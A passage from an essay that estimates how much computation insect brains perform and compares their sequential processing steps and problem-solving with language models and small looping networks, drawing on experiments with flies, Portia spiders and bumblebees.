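Later work has reduced the number of layers but not clearly the amount of computation. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the original network came close to its best performance with only four layers. The paper's own four-layer version has 31 million parameters, more than three times as many as the seven-layer one, mainly because it works in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated pyramidal neuron inputs like those in a living brain, and predicted its voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy by adding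 up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. The two results are compatible, because most of the extra computation may go into the last few per cent of accuracy. Nobody has established whether that extra accuracy matters to an animal.

The network takes more computation than a simple unit, but the equations it replaces took about 2,000 times as long to run. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses a study by Viktor Oláh and colleagues that uses artificial networks in place of such equations to speed up simulations of large circuits.

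Carlsmith also credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with a structural argument that dendrites add only modestly to the compute required. Dendrites form a tree, and a tree cannot have more branching points than inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear step takes 10. Without dendrites, one update takes 1,010 FLOP. With ten branches that each process 100 inputs, it takes 1,120, and even a nonlinear step at every input would raise the total only about elevenfold. This argument depends on the computer updating every input at every time step. If the computer handles inputs only when spikes arrive, as in Carlsmith's formula, but must recompute every branch each millisecond, dendrites could raise the compute required a hundredfold or more.

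### Do insect neurons work the same way?

The finding about cortical neurons is weak evidence about bees. NMDA receptors respond to glutamate, which carries most of the excitation in the mammalian cortex, but in insect brains acetylcholine carries most of it. Insects do have NMDA receptors, but a typical excitatory synapse in a bee's brain does not depend on them. Insect dendrites may still be complicated for other reasons.

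Carlsmith describes an insect neuron that researchers understand unusually well. It is a large cell in the locust's visual system that helps the animal judge when to jump away from an approaching object. The electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body is intricate, but seems to amount to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A program could do the same calculation directly in a few operations, so a faithful model of this neuron would need far more computation than a program that does its job.

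In crabs and lobsters, which are more closely related to insects than mammals are, about 30 neurons control the rhythm of the stomach muscles. Researchers have reproduced these rhythms with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons that have no dendrites. In a simulation of over 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit, very different settings gave almost the same rhythm. The living circuit switches smoothly between rhythms, but the biologist Eve Marder cautions that most such models do not. Even if every neuron needed a Hodgkin–Huxley model, the estimate for a bee would be 10¹² FLOP/s, far below 2 × 10¹⁶.

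### Running a fly's brain on a chip

The fly is the only animal in the table whose whole brain researchers have simulated neuron by neuron, so these simulations can be used to check the formula. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated a female fly's brain on conventional hardware and on Loihi 2, an Intel research chip that handles spikes as separate events. In one test they stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar, and in another they made every neuron fire at random, at average rates from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second. Ye's simulation of the male fly ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and took small images of handwritten digits as input.

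| Hardware | Neurons and connections | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with the Brian 2 program | 140,000 and 15 million | 4.4 s for the sugar test, 10 to 14 s with random firing |
| Twelve Loihi 2 chips | 140,000 and 15 million | 0.05 s for the sugar test, 0.19 to 5.8 s with random firing |
| One FPGA | 166,700 and 25.6 million | 0.87 s on average |

The run times for random firing reflect both terms of the formula. When the firing rate rose eightyfold, Brian 2 slowed by less than 40 per cent, as expected if it spends most of its time updating neurons whether or not they fire. Loihi 2's run time rose thirtyfold, because most of its work is delivering spikes.

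Under Ye's update rule, each update of a neuron takes three multiplications and four additions or subtractions. With 10,000 updates per second for each of 166,700 neurons, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Delivering spikes adds little, since at 0.3 spikes per neuron per second the 25.6 million connections carry only about 8 million events per second. Wang and colleagues also ran their model with steps ten times as long and got broadly similar firing rates. At that setting, Ye's network would need 1.2 × 10⁹ operations per second for its neurons, close to the table's 1.7 × 10⁹ for a fly.

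This agreement shows that the formula is about right for simple neurons, but not whether simple neurons are enough to model a fly's brain. The simulators leave out a great deal. Besides fixing the weights and the delay, they treat every neuron as a single point with no dendrites and use the same equation for all of them. The sugar test had no background activity, and only about 0.3 per cent of the neurons fired.

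Models of simple neurons wired according to the connectome have predicted how neurons respond when a fly tastes food, and later experiments confirmed the predictions. Ye found that when each neuron's state was stored in 24 bits instead of 41, only 42 per cent of spikes had exactly the same timing. But the activity of the network as a whole stayed almost the same, and none of its 10,000 digit classifications changed. At least in this network, a simulation doesn't need to predict every spike to the millisecond.

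Brain simulation is held back by limited knowledge of how neurons work rather than by computing power. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, no simulation yet behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations, mainly because too little was known about how its neurons work.

### What the energy supply allows

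By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, this is also a ceiling on the brain's FLOP/s, and nearly all the estimates above fall below it.

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert lowered the upper limit by estimating that the human cortex uses only about 0.1 watts for computing, which means combining inputs and determining when neurons fire. It uses 35 times as much to send signals over long distances. A tenth of a watt is enough to erase about 3 × 10¹⁹ bits per second. Running the seven-layer network for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, ten times that number. If Levy and Calvert are right, the network must do far more irreversible computing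 than the neuron it imitates. They also found that neurons are about 10⁸ times less efficient than physics allows, so the true figure is probably far below the limit.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that the human brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, much more than Carlsmith's figure. They theorise that small balls of neurons store and process information in long repeating patterns of spikes. They calculate that this much computing needs at least 2.37 watts, which is 79 per cent of the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication, and they take this efficiency as support for their estimate. But the 3 watts include communication. If computing uses only 0.1 watts, as Levy and Calvert estimate for the cortex, the physical minimum for Ma and Guo's figure is more than twenty times the power available.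 Their theory also rests on simulations of very small groups of neurons, often five or ten, so it is a weak reason to raise the figure for humans.

The same principle gives a rough ceiling for a bee. Its brain weighs about a milligram, and if it uses as much power per milligram as a human brain, it runs on about 14 millionths of a watt. That is enough to erase about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. If each FLOP erased one bit, the bee could perform about a quarter of the 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s that the seven-layer network would need for a million neurons. That margin is small, and bee tissue might use more power than human tissue. But a FLOP on a digital chip erases many bits. Ma and Guo's figures imply about 127, which would limit a bee to 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This is still about 3,000 times the formula's middle estimate, so for insects the energy limit excludes only the most extreme views of how much a neuron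 computes.

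## How many steps in a row can a brain compute?

A bee's brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁰ operations per second, but nearly all of them happen in parallel across a million neurons. Far fewer can happen one after another, because each neuron takes about one to ten milliseconds, or longer, to collect incoming spikes, fire and pass the signal on. A computer chip completes a basic operation in about a nanosecond.

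### The 100-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the slowness of neurons limits how minds could work. People recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. If one neural step takes a few milliseconds, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so a theory of recognition that needs a much longer chain must be wrong, however well it predicts what people do.

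The argument was aimed at the AI programs of the time, which ran very long lists of instructions one by one. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the small number of sequential steps a brain can compute the most obvious limit that biology places on theories of thought, and doubted that models built on central control or the manipulation of symbols could work within that limit.

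The limit applies to the length of the chain rather than the amount of work, since a hundred steps that each involve 10¹¹ neurons could include 10¹³ neuron updates. The figure of a hundred is also imprecise, because it depends on what counts as a step. The comparison of the bee with a language model used a ceiling of 1,000 steps per second, based on the fastest rate at which a neuron can fire, but about 100 per second is more realistic for a chain of neurons that each need several inputs before firing. On the other hand, one neuron may do more computation than one artificial layer. If imitating a cortical neuron really takes the seven layers that Beniaguev and colleagues used, a hundred neural steps could be equivalent to 700 artificial layers, though that is probably a large overestimate.

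### Counting the steps in a fly, a primate and a bee

In the 1970s Michael Land and Thomas Collett filmed small houseflies chasing one another and found that the pursuer turned about 30 milliseconds after the fly in front. At 10 milliseconds a step, that leaves time for three steps. Three is a slight overestimate, because the eye needs some of that time to turn light into an electrical signal, and the muscles need some to act.

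For primates, *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* describes experiments in which people reported an animal in a photograph as little as 250 milliseconds after it appeared. Their eyes could move selectively after only 100 to 120 milliseconds. According to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, carry an object's identity within 150 milliseconds, whatever its size or position. By then the signal has passed through the eye, a relay in the middle of the brain and at least three earlier areas of cortex, most of which have more than one neuron in a row. Fifteen steps are enough for this, with few left over.

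A bee that hesitates in front of a flower for five seconds has much more room.

| Behaviour | Time | Steps at 10 ms each | Steps at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housefly turning after its target | 30 ms | 3 | 30 |
| Object identity reaching a primate's inferior temporal cortex | 150 ms | 15 | 150 |
| Person reporting an animal in a photograph | 250 ms | 25 | 250 |
| Bee hesitating in front of a flower | 5 s | 500 | 5,000 |

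The bee's five seconds is illustrative, and its 500 steps are an upper limit. Bees often fly back and forth in front of what they are inspecting, so they may use the time to collect new views instead of doing a longer calculation on one view.

### Loops in a fly larva and in primate vision

No insect has 500 layers of neurons, so to compute 500 steps in a row, its brain has to send signals through the same neurons repeatedly. This recurrence reduces the number of neurons and synapses needed but not the number of operations, since running a circuit ten times takes ten times as much compute as running it once.

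Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, which has 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. To measure how many steps a signal takes through the brain, they simulated signals spreading from the sensory neurons. The more synapses joined two neurons, the more likely a signal was to pass between them. Signals usually reached the neurons that carry commands to the nerve cord in three to six hops, and rarely took more than eight. At 10 milliseconds a hop, eight hops take 80 milliseconds. A larva that takes longer than that to decide must be waiting for new input, relying on slow changes within its cells or sending signals round a loop.

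The fruit fly larva's brain has many loops. Winding and colleagues found that 41 per cent of its neurons send signals back, directly or through others, to at least one of the neurons that send them signals. The loops are concentrated around the mushroom body. On average, a dopamine neuron that drives learning there gets signals back from 57 per cent of the neurons it influences, and a mushroom body output neuron from 45 per cent. For the mushroom body's own cells, which represent the smell or sight, the figure is 0.1 per cent. So the larva seems to represent a stimulus in a single pass and to use its loops for working out what the stimulus is worth and how to respond. Of the neurons that descend to the nerve cord, 37 per cent also connect to other brain neurons, which gives the brain a copy of the command it is sending.

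A wiring diagram can't show how many times a signal travels around a loop. When Winding and colleagues published, nobody had tested whether the larva's paths of six to eight hops work in a living animal. Some loops also run outside the brain. In the adult fly, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that most of the influence on motor neurons comes from sensors in the same part of the body, so a leg's movement changes the signals that control it.

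*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* notes that every forward connection in the primate object pathway is accompanied by at least one connection that does not run forward. Feedback can reach the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. This leaves time for a few loops even within the 150 milliseconds when processing appears to run only forward.

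Kohitij Kar and colleagues tested in 2019 whether those loops matter. They collected hundreds of pictures that primates recognised easily but a network without loops got wrong, and recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys looking at them. The object's identity appeared in this activity about 30 milliseconds, or about three steps, later than it did for pictures the network also got right. Ordinary networks without loops predicted the late activity poorly. Very deep ones did better, and so did shallower ones with loops, which suggests that adding layers can have the same effect as adding loops.

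Experiments on people are consistent with this. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that when pictures were shown faster, the first sweep of activity ended earlier and information about the picture's category appeared later, as if recurrent activity had to make up for the poorer start. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* found that recurrence altered activity in the early visual cortex first and then in an object-selective area, where it shifted the activity towards more complex features.

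### Does Portia trade time for brain size?

If loops can stand in for neurons, an animal with a tiny brain might make up for it by thinking longer. The favourite example is *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often reach them by a roundabout route. In a blog post, the novelist Peter Watts wrote that *Portia* has 600,000 neurons but solves problems that would challenge a mammal with 70 million (Watts, 2009, *Iterating Towards Bethlehem*). According to Watts, the spider sits for up to two hours, takes in the scene one fragment at a time and so emulates a bigger brain. He took the story from a 2006 article in *New Scientist*.

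The detours themselves are well established. *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997) describes tests of 624 *Portia* in 12 layouts. Each spider began on top of a 25-centimetre tower, from which she could see two raised paths made of bent rods, one with a dead spider hung at its end as a lure. To reach the lure, she had to climb down, lose sight of it and find the start of the right path. Many spiders chose neither path, but those that chose usually picked the right one, even in layouts where they had to walk away from the lure and past the start of the wrong path. The preference was statistically clear in five of the six pairs of layouts, and Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule that explained the choices.

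Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, got the same result with 15 species, even though the experimenters removed the prey once the spider had left the tower. In a later review, *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) reported that 251 of these spiders chose correctly and 15 did not. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson describe a further experiment that sometimes added a direct causeway to the prey. When the causeway was there, 49 of 60 spiders headed straight for it, and when it was not, 38 of 60 took the detour. None of the 49 spiders that saw bits of dead leaf instead of prey took the detour.

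These results are good evidence that *Portia* settles on a route before setting off, but almost no evidence that she makes up for a small brain by taking more time. The neuron count is a guess. Cross and colleagues point out that nobody has counted the neurons of any jumping spider, and that estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands. None of the experiments recorded brain activity, and Watts conceded in the comments under the post that the 1997 paper was purely behavioural.

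Tarsitano and Jackson discarded any test in which the spider left the tower without scanning, and did not report how long the scanning took. In the causeway experiment, Cross and Jackson accepted a trial only if the spider spent between ten minutes and an hour on the tower and looked at the important parts of the scene for a total of at least 240 seconds. So we can't tell from these experiments whether a spider that looks for longer chooses better. To test the claim, someone would have to vary the viewing time and check whether accuracy rises with it, and rises more for complicated routes.

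*Portia*'s eyesight may also explain her slowness. Her two main eyes see fine detail, but only in a narrow strip, so she has to point them at one part of the scene after another. An animal with the same eyes and a much larger brain would have to do the same. Ten minutes on the tower is long enough for 60,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each, but nobody knows how many of those steps she uses to decide.

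Small size alone doesn't stop a brain from iterating, since the fly larva's brain fits a great many loops into 3,016 neurons. Cross and colleagues suspect that a spider's brain is too small for anything like the recurrent pathways of primates, which involve huge populations of neurons. They may be right that a spider's brain can't hold populations that large.

### How language models get more steps

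Like a primate's visual system with only 150 milliseconds to work, a transformer can take only a limited number of steps in a row, because it has a fixed number of layers. A model with 48 layers can take 48 steps before it has to produce a token, whether the question is easy or hard. It gets more steps by writing out its reasoning, since each token it writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to 48,000 steps with no extra parameters. The same model would need to write only ten or eleven tokens to match the hesitating bee's 500 steps.

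Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in theory, a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems that split into parallel parts, so that a short chain of steps is enough. If it first writes T tokens of reasoning, it can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can compute. As with the existence-proof argument, this doesn't mean that training would find the right parameters.

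When a language model writes, the loop from its top layer back to its bottom layer carries only the chosen token, which holds at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. The model also keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, but only layers above the one that produced a result can use it. A loop in a brain can return the activity of many neurons at once.

### Small networks that loop

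Some artificial networks also loop internally, without writing anything. Arthur Guez and colleagues designed one with no built-in planning procedure and trained it on puzzles such as Sokoban (*An investigation of model-free planning*, 2019). In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has roughly a million parameters. For each move, it runs its few layers several times, and it carries its internal state over to the next move.

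In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a version with three layers that run three times per move, or nine steps. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state at each square of the board, whether the player would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. The classifiers did far better with the internal state than with the board alone. Together, their predictions formed connected paths that looked like plans. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

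Bush and colleagues tested whether the network acts on these plans by editing them. In levels with a short and a long route, they altered the network's internal state to mark the short route as unused and direct the player towards the long one. The player then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Random edits of similar size had this effect about a third of the time. Similar edits to the path of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

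When they made the player stand still for its first five moves, the network got 15 extra runs through its layers, and its plans grew steadily more accurate. The earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had found that such pauses also help the network solve more levels. In one example, the player pushed a box too early and spoiled the level, but avoided the mistake after waiting for six moves. The experimenters changed only the thinking time, and nobody has done this kind of test on *Portia*. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning even in a Sokoban network without loops, which had to rely on its layers.

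The Tiny Recursive Model goes further in replacing size with repetition. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built it with only two layers and 7 million parameters, fewer than the fruit fly's 25.6 million connected pairs of neurons. It works on a puzzle x with two sets of numbers, a current answer z_H and a scratchpad z_L, and uses the same small network f to update both, as *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) sets out:

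z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x), several times in a row

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L), once

In the main version, the model updates its scratchpad six times and then its answer once, and it runs this cycle three times. With two layers per update, this makes 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 steps. The model can repeat the whole procedure up to 16 times, for a maximum of 672 steps.

The tiny model scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that most large language models of the time did worse, despite having more than 10,000 times as many parameters. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a forerunner with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the tiny model on puzzles that had been kept private, it scored somewhat lower,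 with 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The best large models have since scored far higher.

ARC Prize also replaced the forerunner's network with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found that it did nearly as well, as long as the loop was kept. The loop therefore seems to account for most of the performance. But both small models were trained on the example pairs from the same puzzles they later had to solve, in many recoloured and rotated copies. This makes the comparison favour the small models, because the task is harder for a language model that is seeing a puzzle for the first time.

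### What more steps cannot supply

A loop needs memory to hold its partial results. A system with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if it follows fixed rules and gets no new input, it must start repeating itself after at most 2ᵇ steps, or 1,024 steps for ten bits. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied has much more memory, with 2,048 numbers in each of its three layers, or 32 for each square of the board. A language model that writes out its reasoning gains memory as the text grows.

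*Portia* also has some working memory. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* interprets the detours as a plan that the spider holds in mind once the prey is out of sight. In another experiment that Cross and colleagues review, spiders saw a group of prey, walked a detour and saw the group again up to 21 minutes later. They were less likely to go on if one prey had become two, or two had become three, but a change from three to six made no clear difference. They may remember anything above two as "many". If *Portia* can typically hold only this much detail, extra time on the tower would soon stop helping.

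Repetition can't produce facts either. At about 2 bits per parameter, the figure Allen-Zhu and Li found for language models, the Tiny Recursive Model's 7 million parameters hold less than two megabytes of knowledge. Looping lets the model work out what follows from the puzzle it is given, but can't supply a fact it hasn't stored, such as the capital of Mongolia.

Finally, extra time helps a loop only if learning or evolution has shaped how the loop uses it. The Sokoban network trained on 250 million moves, which would take almost eight years at one move per second. Bush and colleagues saved a copy after every million of the first 50 million moves, and found that the copies benefited reliably from extra thinking time only once their internal plans had formed. The Tiny Recursive Model learned from the correct answer after each round of its loop. By contrast, the spiders in the detour experiments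 grew up in laboratories, had never seen the apparatus and got one attempt each. Cross and colleagues therefore regard the ability as innate, which would mean that it evolved through natural selection.

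## What can insects learn and solve?

*Portia* may be adapted to taking detours, because roundabout routes are part of how she hunts. Bumblebees don't normally move objects in order to climb on them, so a bee that does this to reach food must have worked out at least part of the solution herself. How much she worked out matters for the existence-proof argument, because if she used a simple trick, the experiment proves only that a million neurons are enough for that trick.

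Biologists used to expect insects to learn and solve very little. Karl von Frisch, who discovered the honeybee's dance language, wrote in 1962 that a bee's brain was "not made for thinking" (Giurfa, 2025, *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*).

### Rolling a ball under a flower

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees, which stacked boxes and climbed them to reach it. In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published a bumblebee version of the experiment in *Science*. They replaced the banana with a blue ring that the bees had learned to treat as a flower with sugar in it, and the boxes with a small Styrofoam ball.

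Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes how the experimenters prepared the bees. Each bee first drank from a flower on the floor of an arena, with a ball nearby so that she could get used to it. Then the experimenters covered the flower with the ball, and she had to push the ball away to drink. For the test, they moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits that could hold the ball. The arena was about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, too low for a bee to fly in and too high for her to reach the ceiling from the floor.

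Each bee took the test once, for at most 15 minutes, according to the team's dataset, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026). About three quarters rolled the ball into the right pit and climbed onto it. Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* reports that Loukola had expected 15 to 20 per cent to succeed. At 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a bee's brain performs about 10¹³ operations in 15 minutes.

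Two control groups took the same test, one that had encountered the flower but not the ball and one that had encountered neither. Prisco writes that these bees could not solve the problem, while Courthouse News reports only that they were less likely to solve it.

In the second experiment, a wall with a small opening stood between the ball and the flower. The bee had to find the flower, go back for the ball, and move it through the opening into the right pit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees (73 per cent) succeeded. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* gives the same count without linking it to the wall, and NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* reports a success rate of about 80 per cent with barriers. The two figures may belong to different tasks, since the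 dataset lists one with a single barrier and another with three. With only 22 bees, the true rate could be anywhere between about 50 and 90 per cent.

The third experiment gave each bee a choice between two compartments. She first had a chance to see which one held the flower. In the test, walls hid the flower from the place where the ball lay, and she had to roll the ball into one of the compartments. A bee that guessed would be right half the time. Bhambore and colleagues report that bees succeeded even when they couldn't see the flower at any point while moving the ball towards it.

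### Feedback, play and habit

One simple explanation for the first result is visual feedback. A bee might keep pushing the ball whenever the flower looked closer, without understanding what the ball was for. The walls make this unlikely, because she can't see the flower while she pushes. She does have to remember where it is. The researchers recorded which compartment each bee inspected last before moving the ball, and a bee that had just come from the flower would need to remember its position only briefly.

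Play is harder to rule out. Bumblebees roll balls without any reward, apparently for fun, and with four pits in a small arena, some balls will land in the right one by accident. The two control groups are a poor measure of how often this happens. Loukola told Prisco that bees have to get over a fear of new objects, so bees that had never encountered the ball may have failed because they avoided it. The three-barrier task has a better control, in which bees had the same barriers and ball but no flower. The choice between two compartments also counts against play, because aimless rolling should favour neither side. Courthouse News also reports that most of the successful bees took the ball straight to the right spot.

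The remaining alternative explanation is habit. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball", but this is an overstatement, because they had earned sugar by pushing a ball during the preparation. No control group had become used to the ball without also earning sugar by moving it, so how much that experience contributed is unknown. But habit explains only why the bees touched the ball, because they had moved it away from the flower in the preparation and had to bring it to the flower in the test.

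A mixture of habits might explain the behaviour better. Suppose a bee likes rolling the ball and also wants to return to where she last saw the flower. If she does both at once, the ball arrives under the flower and she climbs onto it, without having planned to use it as a step. This account fits all three experiments, including the ones with hidden flowers. To test it, the experimenters could offer objects that are useless for climbing and see whether bees bring those too. Bhambore told Scientific American that the team wants to find out whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one.

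The experiments are therefore good evidence that a bumblebee can remember a hidden place and take an object there on her first attempt, but weaker evidence that she knows why the object helps. A few of the bees that failed had instead hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there, which the researchers could not record as a success. Loukola suggests that others may have been stressed, hungry or unmotivated.

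### Learning from other bees

In an earlier experiment, from 2017, Loukola worked at Queen Mary University of London with bumblebees that had to move a ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar. Some bees first watched another bee do it, some watched a hidden magnet move the ball, and some saw no demonstration. Those that had watched a bee learned best. They also improved on what they saw. The demonstrator always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the nearer ones in place, but when all three were free the observers usually chose the nearest. The university's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* reports that bees also used a ball of a different colour from the one they knew.

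Seeing a magnet move the ball helped the bees less than seeing another bee move it, but this does not show that observers understood the demonstration. Seeing another bee feed beside a ball may simply make balls attractive, and the nearest ball is the easiest to try. The bees could also see the goal and correct their course as they pushed, which the walls prevented in the 2026 experiment.

Later experiments tested whether bees can learn from each other something they could not discover alone. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues built a box that bees could open in two ways, and trained one bee to use one of them. The habit spread through her colony, and the other bees kept to her method even after discovering the alternative. But in colonies without a trained bee, some bees still opened the box, though less skilfully.

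*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), also led by Alice Bridges, describes a harder box, based on one with five locks that other researchers had given to cockatoos. In the bees' version, a bee had to push one tab out of the way before she could push another to turn the lid, and the first push brought no reward. Untrained bees never opened the box, even with access to it on up to 24 days. The experimenters could teach the first step only after adding a temporary reward for it. Yet a third of the bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

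The untrained colonies rule out that observers would have found the solution anyway, but not that they learned it by association. If a bee has often seen a nestmate at the first tab shortly before food appeared, the tab may become attractive in itself, so that she pushes it without knowing what it blocks. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016) gives a similar explanation for how bees learned from each other to pull a string that drags an artificial flower out from under a transparent table. Only 2 of 110 untrained bees worked out how to do this. The experimenters taught others in stages, starting with the flower half covered and moving it further under the table as the bees improved.

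If association explains a behaviour, then the behaviour is simple and needs little computation. Honeybees stick out their tongues when sugar touches their antennae, and if a smell regularly comes just before the sugar, they soon do the same in response to the smell alone. Giurfa describes an experiment in which a researcher stimulated a single neuron instead of giving the bees sugar, and they still learned the smell.

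### Recognising a rhythm

*Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees* (Barron, 2026) describes a study by Zijie Zeng, Andrew Barron and colleagues, also published in *Science*. The researchers trained bumblebees to feed from artificial flowers with flashing lights, where one rhythm meant sugar and others did not. The bees still picked the right rhythm when it ran faster or slower. In another test, bees learned a rhythm as vibrations in the floor of a maze and then recognised it as flashes of light.

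A bee could solve the first task without a sense of rhythm by learning how long each flash lasts or how many come per second. Changing the tempo rules out these two cues because it alters them. Switching from vibration to light rules out cues specific to one sense, such as the brightness of the flower. But the share of the time that the signal is on stays the same through both changes. A light or vibration that is on for two seconds out of three is still on two-thirds of the time at double speed. The experiments rule out this cue only if the rewarded and unrewarded rhythms are on for the same share of the time.

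Barron also says that bees currently learn such tasks faster and abstract better than the best AI, but gives no results for an AI model trained on the same rhythms.

### Rules and numbers

Some of what bees learn is provably beyond the simplest kind of association. In a task called negative patterning, smells A and B each bring sugar on their own, but the two together bring nothing. Honeybees learn to avoid the mixture, whereas a learner that adds up what it knows about A and B would expect the mixture to be better than either smell alone. A single artificial unit can't solve this either-but-not-both problem, but adding one unit that responds only to the mixture is enough. Giurfa reports that bees need their mushroom bodies for such problems.

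Honeybees also learn rules such as "choose the one that matches" or "choose the one above", and can transfer what they have learned from one sense to another. Shaowu Zhang and colleagues found in 2004 that bees can sort photographs into kinds such as landscapes and flowers. Memorising each picture cannot explain a bee's success with new examples, but all the pictures may share some visual feature that the experimenters overlooked.

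This worry is strongest for experiments on number. In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained honeybees to choose the picture with fewer shapes. When one of the pictures was blank, the bees tended to choose it, as if zero came before one. A year later the same group taught 14 bees to add and subtract. Each bee saw a picture of some shapes and then chose between two others. If the shapes were blue, the correct picture had one more shape, and if they were yellow, it had one fewer. After 100 training trials, the bees were right in roughly 60 to 75 per cent of tests, where guessing would give 50.

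Pictures with more shapes usually also have more edges or more fine detail. In 2021, HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues tested whether bees were using cues like these. They trained bees on pictures of the usual kind, then showed them new ones in which number and the other cues pointed to different answers, and found that the bees had learned the other cues. A simple network model that could not count also learned the task, and it reproduced behaviour that other researchers had taken as evidence of a number sense. A blank picture has the fewest edges, so a bee that had learned to prefer fewer edges would choose it without any idea of zero. In the arithmetic task, a bee could get many answers right by choosing the busier picture after blue and the emptier one after yellow.

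Bees may still be able to count, despite MaBouDi's result. Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan found better evidence of counting in 2008, when they trained honeybees to look for food at a particular landmark in a tunnel, such as the third. The bees passed the landmarks one at a time, so they couldn't identify the right one from a single view. They still searched at about the right landmark when the experimenters changed the spacing, so they weren't just measuring distance. They could do this for numbers up to about four. Keeping track of four landmarks takes very little memory, so the experiment doesn't show that a million neurons can do arithmetic.

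### Where bees fail

String-pulling experiments also show how narrow a bee's solution can be. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* concludes that it largely does not. Bumblebees with no experience of strings did not distinguish between a string connected to a flower and one with a gap in it. Experienced bees preferred the connected string, even in a new colour, but they seem to have compared it with a remembered image of the strings that had worked before. New Caledonian crows, which are known for using tools, do no better on this problem. When they could not see the food getting closer as they pulled, none clearly preferred the connected string, so failing this task is little evidence of brain size.

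Small details of an experiment can also change the result. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022) trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a goal that matched a given colour. How well the bees did depended on which pair of colours the experimenters used. Testing only one pair could have made bees seem better or worse at matching than they are.

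Bees also differ from each other. *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* reports the finding in its title for a North American species foraging on artificial flowers. In most of these experiments, a sizeable share of the animals never found the solution: about a quarter with the ball, two thirds of the observers with the two-step box, and nearly all of the untrained bees with the string. One success is enough to show that a brain of this size can solve a task, provided it was not luck, but a forecaster who wants to know what such a brain does reliably also needs to look at the failures.

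### Extra circuits in a bee's brain

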